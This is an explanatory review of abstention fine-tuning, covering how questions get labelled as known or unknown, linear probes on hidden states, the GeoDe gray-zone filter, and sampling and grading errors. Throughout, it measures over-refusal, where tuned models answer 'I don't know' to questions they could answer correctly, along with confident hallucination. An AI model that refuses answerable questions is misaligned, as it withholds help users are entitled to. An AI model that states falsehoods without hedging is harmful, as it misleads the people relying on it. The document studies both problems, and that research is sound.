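# Using linear probes to label what a language model knows and to filter ambiguous training examples

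## Teaching a model to say "I don't know", and what a linear probe is

Abstention fine-tuning trains a language model to answer the questions it can answer and to say "I don't know" to the rest. A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, picking a likely continuation of what came before. Before training, someone has to sort many questions into known ones, which the model answers correctly under a stated grading rule, and unknown ones, which it answers incorrectly. This sorting is error-prone, and one proposed remedy is to apply a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to the model's internal activations and discard the questions on which the probe's output is closest to 50/50.

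Models need to be taught to say "I don't know" because they tend to answer whether or not they know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for them. First, some facts are too rare to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from that training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Second, most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average,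 while "I don't know" earns zero.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models with publicly available weights 142 factual questions. The models answered 98.3% of the clearly worded questions, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. The researchers also asked versions of the questions with a key detail removed. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, such as "I think".

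Stronger models differ in how often they abstain when they can't answer correctly. On a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the highest accuracy the firm had measured, 67.2%, but still attempted an answer to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right. On a revised version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon usually abstained instead, giving wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it did not get right. However, a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0% on this measure, so the score means little without the model's accuracy.

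### The R-Tuning recipe

Much later work starts from a method that Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) described in *R-Tuning*. The method uses fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a modest set of worked examples. The researchers asked the model each training question once and compared its answer with the reference answer. They put the questions where the two matched in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set. They then wrote a target response for every question and fine-tuned the model on these targets, which adjusts its weights to make each token of the target more probable given the question and the preceding tokens.

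In the main R-Tuning method, Zhang and colleagues kept every reference answer and appended "I am sure" or "I am unsure". People usually describe R-Tuning as if it were the variant, R-Tuning-R, which keeps the reference answer where the model was right and substitutes one of 16 expressions of ignorance where it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues preferred the main method, partly because substitution discards correct answers that the model could have learned from. Later work on abstention fine-tuning mostly used substitution anyway.

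On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 37.79% of the test questions correctly. After training with the R-Tuning-R variant, it answered only 44.11% of the questions, and 85.95% of those answers were correct. Correct answers therefore stayed at about 38% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from about 62% to about 6%.

Fine-tuning did make the model refuse some questions it had previously answered correctly. The original model had scored 72.23% on the questions that the tuned model chose to answer, and those correct answers make up about 32% of the whole test. The original model had also answered another 6% of the test correctly, but the tuned model refused those questions. They account for nearly one in six of the original model's correct answers. The total number of correct answers held steady only because fine-tuning also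 turned some earlier wrong answers into right ones.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is answering "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered correctly. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure it as the share of known questions that the model refuses. They found that R-Tuning made over-refusal worse in models that receive documents from a search system along with the question.

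Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, illustrate the problem with more dramatic figures than the ParaRel ones. They report that after abstention fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google. The numbers come from *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* by Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), who sampled ten answers to each question from Llama-2-7b-chat and counted the question as known only if all ten were correct. The 45.05% and 24.65% are the shares of questions that passed this test, not measured accuracies. A model's ordinary accuracy also includes questions it gets right only some of the time, so it would normally be higher, and the real loss of correct answers was probably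 larger than these figures suggest.

On TriviaQA, the fine-tuned model wrongly refused questions labelled "known", which made up 19.24% of all test questions. Since 45.05% of the test questions had that label, its over-refusal rate was about 43%. But it properly refused 46.19% of all questions and answered only 6.00% wrongly. When instructed to reply "I don't know" if it did not know, the untuned model answered 37.36% correctly and properly refused 29.58%, while the remaining third were either answered wrongly or needlessly refused.

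Bad labels can't fully explain the results. Cheng and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse response, using the same rule for telling known questions from unknown ones. That model answered 39.30% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, far more than the 28.57% from ordinary fine-tuning, though its proper refusals dropped to 38.59%. Cleaner labels are therefore one of several ways to improve the results. The case for them starts from an observation by Zhu and colleagues that questions with similar representations inside the model often have opposite targets, an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other.

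### Hidden states, probes and distances

A language model splits its input into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector from that token and the ones before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. Because a token's vector can depend on all the earlier tokens, the hidden state at the last token of a question can carry information about the whole question. The model computes this hidden state before it produces any of its answer.

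A linear probe is a classifier that someone trains on hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. The usual choice is logistic regression. Take the hidden states for some thousands of questions, attach the label 1 to each known question and 0 to each unknown one, and fit the formula

p(known) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

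Wherever w·x + b equals zero, the probe gives a probability of exactly one half. With two numbers per hidden state those points form a straight line; with 4,096 they form a flat surface that mathematicians call a hyperplane. The signed distance of a hidden state from it is

d = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distance is positive on the "known" side and negative on the other.

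Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the fitting gave w = (1.5, 2) and b = −5. Then ‖w‖ = √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5, and three invented questions come out like this:

| Question | Hidden state x | w·x + b | Signed distance d | p(known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 5 | 2 | 0.993 |
| B | (2, 1.1) | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| C | (1, 0.5) | −2.5 | −1 | 0.076 |

Question B is a near-boundary example. If its second number changes from 1.1 to 0.9, the probability drops to 0.45 and the probe labels the question unknown. The same change to A or C would not alter their labels.

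Because ‖w‖ is the same for every question, sorting questions by their distance from the hyperplane gives the same order as sorting them by how far the probability lies from one half. The distance helps us picture the probe's confidence but adds no information to it. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) interpret a positive distance as the model believing that it can answer. (Their printed formula has absolute-value bars, which rule out negative distances, but their procedure relies on the sign.) This interpretation goes beyond what a successful probe establishes, which is only that the hidden states carry enough information to predict the label. The model may or may not use that information when it answers.

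### Ranking and calibration

Researchers often measure how well a probe separates known questions from unknown ones by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen known question scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, with a tie counting as half. If two known questions have signed distances of 2 and 0.08, and two unknown questions have −1 and 0.5, the known question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. Sadi and colleagues used the same measure to see how well hedged wording separates wrong answers from right ones, and got 0.56.

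The AUROC depends only on the order of a probe's scores, while calibration depends on their values. If a calibrated probe assigns a probability of 0.8 to a batch of questions, the model answers about 80% of them correctly. A probe can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. For example, if a model knows 45% of the questions in a collection, a probe that outputs 0.45 for every question is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, so it can't distinguish the questions the model knows from the ones it doesn't.

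A common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 0.5 scores 0.25. Zhou and colleagues measured it for a LLaMA model answering English questions without supporting documents. One way of asking the model to state its confidence in words scored 0.445, worse than always saying 0.5. Confidence computed from agreement among repeated answers scored 0.127.

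A probe can have a good AUROC and still have its hyperplane in the wrong place, which matters for a filter that discards questions near the hyperplane. Adding a constant to b shifts the hyperplane without changing the ranking of the questions, so the AUROC stays the same. But the shift changes which questions lie near the hyperplane, and so which ones the filter discards.

An and colleagues combine these pieces in a method they call GeoDe, for "geometric denoising". They train a probe on questions graded by the model's own answers, use it to label more questions, discard those whose hidden states lie near the hyperplane (the "gray zone") and fine-tune the model on the rest. The method assumes that unreliable labels sit mostly near the hyperplane, so a model trained without them should over-refuse less and hallucinate less. They tried it on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and they concede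 that abstention fine-tuning carries a risk of over-refusal even with the filter. A question near the hyperplane may have a bad label, but it may instead be one that the model gets right about half the time. In that case, the filter removes examples from the region where the model has to learn when to answer and when to abstain.

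## Labelling questions as known or unknown from the model's own answers

A linear probe learns from labels made by grading the model's own answers. Researchers differ in how many answers they collect, how they grade them and how many must be correct for a question to count as known. The same question can therefore be labelled known under one procedure and unknown under another.

### One answer or ten

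Zhang and colleagues took each R-Tuning label from a single answer, and An and colleagues do the same in GeoDe for the 10,000 TriviaQA questions that train their probe. GeoDe generates answers by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so running the model again with the same prompt gives the same answer and label. This consistency doesn't show that the model is confident, because greedy decoding picks the top token whether it is nearly certain or only slightly more probable than another.

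The alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. The temperature setting controls how often less probable tokens come up, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. The fraction of correct answers among ten samples is a rough estimate of the probability that the model answers correctly, and comparing that estimate with a threshold gives the label, known or unknown.

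Cheng and colleagues label a question known only if the model answers it correctly ten times out of ten. They label every other question unknown and discard none. They therefore train the model to say "I don't know" even to questions it gets right nine times in ten, which accounts for some of the correct answers it lost. With lower thresholds, the model answered more questions correctly but properly refused fewer.

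CASAL, a method from Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), trains part of a single layer to shift the model's hidden states, but it needs the same labels as ordinary abstention fine-tuning. They sample ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. They label a question known if at least seven answers are correct and unknown if at least seven are incorrect, and they exclude questions with four, five or six correct answers. The rule for unknown questions comes from their algorithm and appendix. Their main text mistakenly gives it as fewer than three *incorrect* answers, which would put the questions the model knows best in the unknown set. Replacing "incorrect" with "correct" would not fully fix the error, because it would allow at most two correct answers instead of three.

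Yang and colleagues tried thresholds from three to eight and report that CASAL reduced hallucinations at all of them, although thresholds of five and six separated known from unknown questions less cleanly than seven. At five or below, their algorithm drops no questions, so CASAL doesn't seem to depend much on dropping the questions that fall between known and unknown.

The strictest rule is what An and colleagues call R-Tuning-01, which they compare with GeoDe. It samples ten answers to each question and keeps the question only if all ten are correct or all ten are wrong. This consistency filter removes ambiguous questions without using hidden states. On TriviaQA, it did slightly worse than GeoDe's best version.

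### The four SliCK categories

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sort questions more finely. They applied their scheme, SliCK (short for "sampling-based categorization of knowledge"), to Google's PaLM 2-S model. The questions, such as "Where was [person] born?", come from EntityQuestions, a collection made from database entries.

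Each prompt starts with four worked examples of the same type of question. The researchers made ten such prompts with different random examples. For each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, which makes 170 answers per question.

| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Stated share | Share from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | 24% | 24% |
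| MaybeKnown | some correct, some wrong | any result | 23% | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% | 34% |

The stated shares come from a footnote. They differ slightly from those in the last column, which are based on the paper's counts for its 81,700 training questions.

Whether the model's greedy answer to a MaybeKnown question is correct depends on the prompt. For the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, the model answered Belmopan with some prompts and Punta Gorda, the correct answer, with others. About a quarter of the questions were MaybeKnown. If they were labelled from a single greedy answer, their labels would depend on which worked examples were in the prompt. A strict filter would also discard these questions, yet training on them alone gave Gekhman and colleagues their best overall test accuracy.

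SliCK defines "known" very broadly. If each sample has a 1% chance of being correct and the samples are independent, a question has an 80% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 160. It would then count as WeaklyKnown, whereas Cheng and colleagues would almost certainly label it unknown. The Unknown category therefore contains few questions that the model partly knows. Even after fine-tuning, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. With fewer than ten prompts, the figure was higher because more partly known questions were labelled Unknown.

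### Sampling error

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p and its samples are independent, two labels each based on one sample will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). When p is 0.5, they disagree 50% of the time and the label from one sample is arbitrary. Even when p is 0.9, they disagree 18% of the time.

Ten samples help, but less than one might expect. When p is 0.5, there are 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. Seven or more are right in 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 176 of them, so CASAL's rule labels the question known 17.2% of the time. By symmetry it labels the question unknown 17.2% of the time and drops it in the remaining 65.6%. (With a cut-off of two correct answers instead of three, the unknown label would come up 5.5% of the time.)

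The table gives the chances for other values of p, rounded to whole percentages.

| p | One sample: known | Ten of ten, else unknown: known | CASAL: known / unknown / dropped | R-Tuning-01: known / unknown / dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% | 99 / 0 / 1% | 35 / 0 / 65% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 3% | 65 / 1 / 34% | 3 / 0 / 97% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 17 / 17 / 66% | 0 / 0 / 100% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 1 / 65 / 34% | 0 / 3 / 97% |
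| 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 0 / 99 / 1% | 0 / 35 / 65% |

R-Tuning-01 keeps only one in 512 of the 50/50 questions, but it also discards about two thirds of the questions that the model gets right nine times in ten, which most people would say the model knows. CASAL's rule keeps nearly all of those, but also lets a third of the 50/50 questions into the training set with labels no better than chance.

The damage depends on how many such questions there are, and the published counts differ widely. Yang and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1-8B imply that their rule dropped about 7% of TriviaQA, whereas MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown together make up about 40% of the questions in SliCK. The models and datasets differ, but the count also depends partly on how thoroughly researchers test for inconsistency. For SliCK, Gekhman and colleagues varied the prompt, asked each question 17 times as often as Yang and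 colleagues did, and counted any inconsistency.

### Grading errors

Sampling error would remain even with a perfect grader, and real graders also make mistakes. Accepting a wrong answer trains the model to answer a question it doesn't know, which encourages hallucination, while rejecting a right answer trains it to refuse a question it does know.

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) shows how to correct for this on true/false questions. It retested models on questions where they had chosen an "unknown" option, this time without that option. If a model knows a share α of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is P = α + (1 − α)/2, so α = 2P − 1. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across six model-dataset pairs. By this formula, the models knew between about 5% and 67% of the answers.

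Repeated sampling catches guesses that vary. A model that guesses at random on a true/false question has only a 0.1% chance of being right ten times in a row. But if the model has a habitual guess, such as always naming the same country, and it happens to be right, the question counts as known at every threshold.

Other mistakes come from how the grader compares answers. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, so it rarely passes a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues inspected 100 answers that had failed exact match and found that 90 were wrong. Six were paraphrases of the reference, and the other four were more general or more specific than it. Exact match suited their setting because the worked examples showed the model what format to use, and they had removed the roughly 4% of questions with more than one listed answer. Chat models often reply in full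 sentences, which fail exact match even when the answer is correct.

Cheng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues instead check whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the response. According to earlier work that Cheng and colleagues cite, this check agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and more than 80% on Natural Questions. It accepts correct answers in wordy responses, but it can also accept muddled ones. For example, Yang and colleagues show a model's response when asked which city Batman was born in. The response first gives Gotham City, then says he was born in a manor in the English countryside, "not in a city". A search for "Gotham City" would mark this response correct.

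An and colleagues use a second language model as the judge. They show Llama3.1-8B-Instruct the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and ask whether the two answers mean the same. To test this judge, they graded the same answers with another small model, Gemma2-9B-IT, and computed Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two judges' kappa was 0.956 on TriviaQA, 0.932 on SimpleQA (a set of deliberately hard factual questions), 0.912 on Natural Questions and 0.828 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. If both judges pass two thirds of the answers, they would agree on 5/9 of them by chance, so a kappa of 0.956 means they disagree on about 2% of answers, and 0.828 means about 8%. An and colleagues looked at the SciQ disagreements and found that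 some questions have several valid answers but only one reference answer.

Kappa can look misleadingly low when nearly all answers fall in one class, as *CLEV* (2025) reports for TriviaQA. A more serious limitation is that two judges can agree and both be wrong. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic graders with people on 400 TriviaQA questions answered by nine models. It measured agreement with Scott's pi, which also corrects for chance, on a scale up to 100.

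Human graders scored 96 against their own majority vote. Llama-3 8B scored only 59, although it agreed with people on more than 80% of answers. Searching for the reference answer inside the response scored 64, and exact match scored about 32. Thakur and colleagues also found that judge models tend to be lenient, and two small judges could easily share that error. Llama-3 8B is the predecessor of GeoDe's judge, and the prompts differed, so the 59 doesn't apply directly to that judge. Still, the high kappas in GeoDe don't show that its labels match human judgments.

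Larger judge models agree more closely with human graders. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), Llama-3.1 70B reached a kappa of 0.93 with human graders when grading GPT-3.5's answers on TriviaQA.

### What the labels cost

TriviaQA has 87,622 training questions, so labelling each from one answer requires that many generated answers, and using ten samples per question requires 876,220. SliCK's procedure would need about 14.9 million. Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million for their own dataset, and they give the computation this required as one reason for testing only one model. If a model judges the answers, each answer also needs a grading call.

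The unanimous rule excludes a question once it has one right answer and one wrong answer, so sampling can stop there. A question the model answers correctly half the time would need only about three samples on average.

Some methods label questions without grading the model's answers. For a variant called R-Tuning-U, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and computed their entropy, u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), where p(a) is the share of samples giving answer a. Ten identical answers give zero, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. They put the half of the questions with the highest entropy in the uncertain set. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes a related method, SE-Tuning, which first groups answers that mean the same thing.

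*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) requires only one greedy answer per question. It averages the model's log-probabilities for the answer's tokens and sets "I'm not sure" as the target for the questions with the lowest averages. In both this method and R-Tuning-U, the researcher chooses in advance what fraction of questions to treat as uncertain, regardless of how much the model knows. Neither method detects confident mistakes. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero, so R-Tuning-U would treat the question as certain.

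GeoDe requires less grading. An and colleagues generate and grade one answer each for 10,000 of the TriviaQA questions. Sampling ten answers to every question in the set would require about 88 times as many answers. The probe labels the other 77,622 questions. One version of GeoDe still has to generate an answer to each of these, because its probe uses the hidden state at the end of the answer. The other version uses the hidden state at the end of the question, so the model only has to process the question once.

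## Training a probe to predict whether the model will answer correctly

Once the questions have labels, fitting a probe takes little computation. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted theirs to 10,000 stored hidden states in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. It is harder to choose which hidden state to give the probe, and then to find out what the probe has learned to detect.

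### The last question token or the last answer token

The two versions of GeoDe give the probe different hidden states. One uses the hidden state at the last token of the question, which An and colleagues call TBG ("token before generation"). The other uses the hidden state at the last token of the answer, which they call SLT ("second last token") because an end-of-text marker follows it.

A probe on the question token predicts whether the model will answer correctly, while a probe on the answer token assesses one particular answer. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) use both in *HARISSA*, a system for running small models without a cloud service. The system uses a probe on the last prompt token to skip models that will probably fail, and a probe on the last answer token to decide whether to deliver the answer or pass the question to a person.

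An and colleagues found that neither version of GeoDe was consistently better. The answer token can carry more information, because its hidden state depends on the answer as well as the question. An argument for using the question token is that a fine-tuned model has to choose between answering and saying "I don't know" when it has processed only the question and is about to produce its first token. If a mistake shows up in the hidden states only after the model has written it out, the model will have trouble learning to refuse in advance.

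A probe can also use the average of the hidden states over all the answer's tokens. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) did this for a different task, detecting whether a retrieved passage supports a response that another model wrote. Averaging gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the second-last token. Trivia answers are only a few tokens long, so GeoDe would probably gain less from averaging.

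### Which layer to use

GeoDe uses the final layer, but most researchers who compared layers got better results from earlier ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the layer. Early layers did poorly, and the AUROC levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B (counting from zero) and 22 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

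Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tested Qwen3-8B, one of the two main models in the GeoDe experiments. Across three datasets, the median best layer was 25 of 36 for both the question token and the answer token. In their 32-billion-parameter model, it was 53 or 57 of 64, depending on the token. They suggest choosing a layer by counting back from the last one, since the best layer was typically 7 to 11 layers before it in all three of their models.

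It is unclear how much GeoDe loses by using the final layer. In Rathmayr and colleagues' task, switching from the best layer to the final one lowered AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078. A loss of that size would matter to a filter. When a layer separates known from unknown questions less well, more questions end up near the hyperplane, including some that would have been far from it at a better layer. The filter would discard those questions even though their labels were fine.

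### Keeping the probe from memorising

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers gives the probe 4,096 weights and a constant to adjust. That is enough to fit almost any 4,097 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. With 10,000 examples, a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed, but the probe can still fit a lot of noise. An and colleagues therefore use L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. Fitting then means minimising

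−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where y is a question's label (1 or 0), p is the probe's probability that the question is known, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero, the probe fits the training labels as closely as it can. A larger λ keeps the weights small unless many examples support them.

The strength of the penalty can matter more than the choice of layer. Rathmayr and colleagues trained a probe on 15,090 examples from a model with 5,120 numbers per hidden state, using their software's default penalty. Its AUROC was 0.9995 on the training examples but 0.801 on new ones. Reducing each hidden state to its 512 main directions of variation raised the AUROC on new examples to 0.894. Tuning the penalty instead raised it slightly more.

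Rathmayr and colleagues also rescale each number to have the same spread before fitting. Otherwise the penalty would restrict some numbers more than others, because even a small weight on a widely varying number has a large effect. The averages used for rescaling should come from the training questions alone, as should anything else learned from data.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid most of this by using a simpler probe, which has no penalty to tune. They average the hidden states of the questions the model answered correctly, average those of the questions it answered incorrectly, and take the difference between the two averages as w. A question's score is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint between the averages.

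The simpler probe may also transfer better to other datasets. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) compares a direction of this type with logistic regression for predicting whether a passage contains the answer to a question. On the dataset used for training, logistic regression detected 86 to 87% of the unanswerable questions and the direction detected 82 to 84%. On other datasets, detection fell by an average of 30.2% for logistic regression and 7.4% for the direction. GeoDe applies its probe to more questions from the dataset it was trained on, which is the setting where logistic regression did better.

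More complicated classifiers seem to add little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets. In all 12 combinations, both types of probe had AUROCs above 0.9, and the two differed by at most 0.01. The task was easier than GeoDe's, though, because the probes had to tell apart a true and a false answer to the same prompt, both supplied by the dataset rather than written by the model.

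Each test set in that study also had only about 80 items, which gives an AUROC of 0.91 a standard error of roughly 0.03. Aiersilan appears to have picked the best layer by its score on those same items, so the absolute scores are probably a little high. The comparison between linear and non-linear probes is more trustworthy, because other researchers got similar results. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), for example, logistic regression performed about as well as neural networks and decision trees.

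### How many questions, and which ones

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from as few as 160 questions, and 2,560 questions worked as well as their full training set of 48,540. But their probe only estimates two averages. Logistic regression fits thousands of weights together, so the 10,000 questions in GeoDe are not obviously too many.

An and colleagues keep those 10,000 questions apart from the 77,622 that the probe later labels and filters. Rathmayr and colleagues' figure of 0.9995 shows why this is necessary. A probe that has memorised its training questions will put nearly all of them on the side of the hyperplane that matches their labels, often far from the hyperplane itself. If a grader wrongly marks an answer as correct and that question is in the training set, the probe may learn to place it well inside the "known" side. The filter, which is meant to remove such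 errors, would then keep the question as a reliable example.

If every question already has a graded label, ten-fold cross-validation can use all of them for both training and scoring. It splits the questions into ten groups, trains a probe on nine, scores the tenth, and repeats until every group has scores. Each score comes from a probe that wasn't trained on that question's label. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) evaluate their probes this way in *Masked by Consensus*. Near-duplicate questions should go in the same group, because otherwise a probe can memorise one question's label and apply it to the other.

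### How well the probes predict correctness

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran the most direct test of question-token probes. They trained each probe on TriviaQA, then tested it on held-out TriviaQA questions and on five other datasets. Three cover factual knowledge: the birth years of notable people, which countries cities are in, and which countries won Olympic gold medals. The other two are simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The table gives the AUROCs.

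| Model | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
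| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |

On TriviaQA, the probes scored a known question higher than an unknown one about three quarters of the time or slightly more. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage did much worse there, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.64.

The probes transferred fairly well to simple arithmetic and to the other factual questions, apart from the Olympic medals. They were close to useless on GSM8K, where probes trained on TriviaQA classified 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 65 to 67% for probes trained on GSM8K itself. So the hidden states contain some information about success on word problems, but in a different direction from the one that works for trivia. Mrykhin and Malykh found even weaker transfer when they trained linear probes on two of three datasets (TriviaQA, GSM8K and the medical exam questions of MedQA)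 and tested them on the third, with AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.57.

A probe may rank questions well on a new dataset but still classify many of them wrongly. On the city questions, the probe trained on TriviaQA for Ministral 8B had a good AUROC of 0.840 but classified only 50.0% correctly, because its cut-off was in the wrong place. A probe trained on city questions classified 77.4% correctly.

### Do larger models make better subjects?

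The largest model tested, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, has the highest AUROC on TriviaQA and on the medals, but the second lowest on notable people. The 32-billion-parameter model does worse on TriviaQA than three of the four small ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal is strongest in their largest model, but a single 70B model isn't enough to establish a trend with size.

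Mrykhin and Malykh compared three sizes of Qwen3. An ordinary linear probe on TriviaQA answers had an AUROC of 0.766 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.762 for 8 billion and 0.755 for 32 billion. They then added a few trainable vectors to the model's input and trained them together with the probe, without changing the model's weights. This raised the AUROC to 0.793, 0.856 and 0.868 respectively. The larger models therefore did have more usable information, which the ordinary probe failed to extract. Overfitting may be part of the reason, since larger models have longer hidden states and Mrykhin and Malykh used the same default L2 penalty that caused problems for Rathmayr and colleagues.

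*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs for detecting errors in written-out reasoning of 0.669 for a 7-billion-parameter model, 0.762 at 14 billion and 0.977 at 72 billion. This is encouraging for large models, though the task is different. An and colleagues suggest that a single linear direction may capture less of what matters in models larger than those they tested.

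### Difficulty, popularity and truth

A probe might predict correctness by learning which questions are hard in general, without detecting anything about what this particular model knows. To test this, Ashuach and colleagues took three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes to predict one model's correctness from a different model's hidden states. On full sets of factual questions, these probes did about as well as probes trained on the model's own hidden states in two of the three cases.

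This is because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where the models differed, the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5%, but none in mathematics. General difficulty is usually a good clue for sorting questions into known and unknown, but it gives the wrong label when a model knows an obscure fact or doesn't know a common one.

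Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious problem in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, where they argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject of the question, and much less whether the answer is true. For example, a model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and then use the same association to say that he was born there. For an obscure person, the model has no such association and produces a plausible city.

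Cheang and colleagues separated these two types of error. They ran 12,293 factual prompts through LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, then ran them again while blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to later tokens. They classed an error as associated with the subject if blocking changed the model's next-token predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

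They then trained classifiers to separate each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA.

| What the classifier used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token, final layer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject (Wikipedia page views) | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probe and a count of page views both easily detected errors about subjects the model knew little about. On associated errors, the probe did only moderately well, while page views and answer probability did no better than chance.

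Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as those that depend strongly on the subject's name, as correct answers do. This definition builds in some of the similarity between the two, as they acknowledge for one of their measurements. Still, it doesn't guarantee that a probe trained specifically on these errors would struggle to detect them.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) reports a related pattern. Lu tested four models of up to 14 billion parameters, comparing wrong answers that a model judged right with right answers that it judged wrong. Probes trained on correctness often scored the wrong answers higher, so they were following the model's own judgment.

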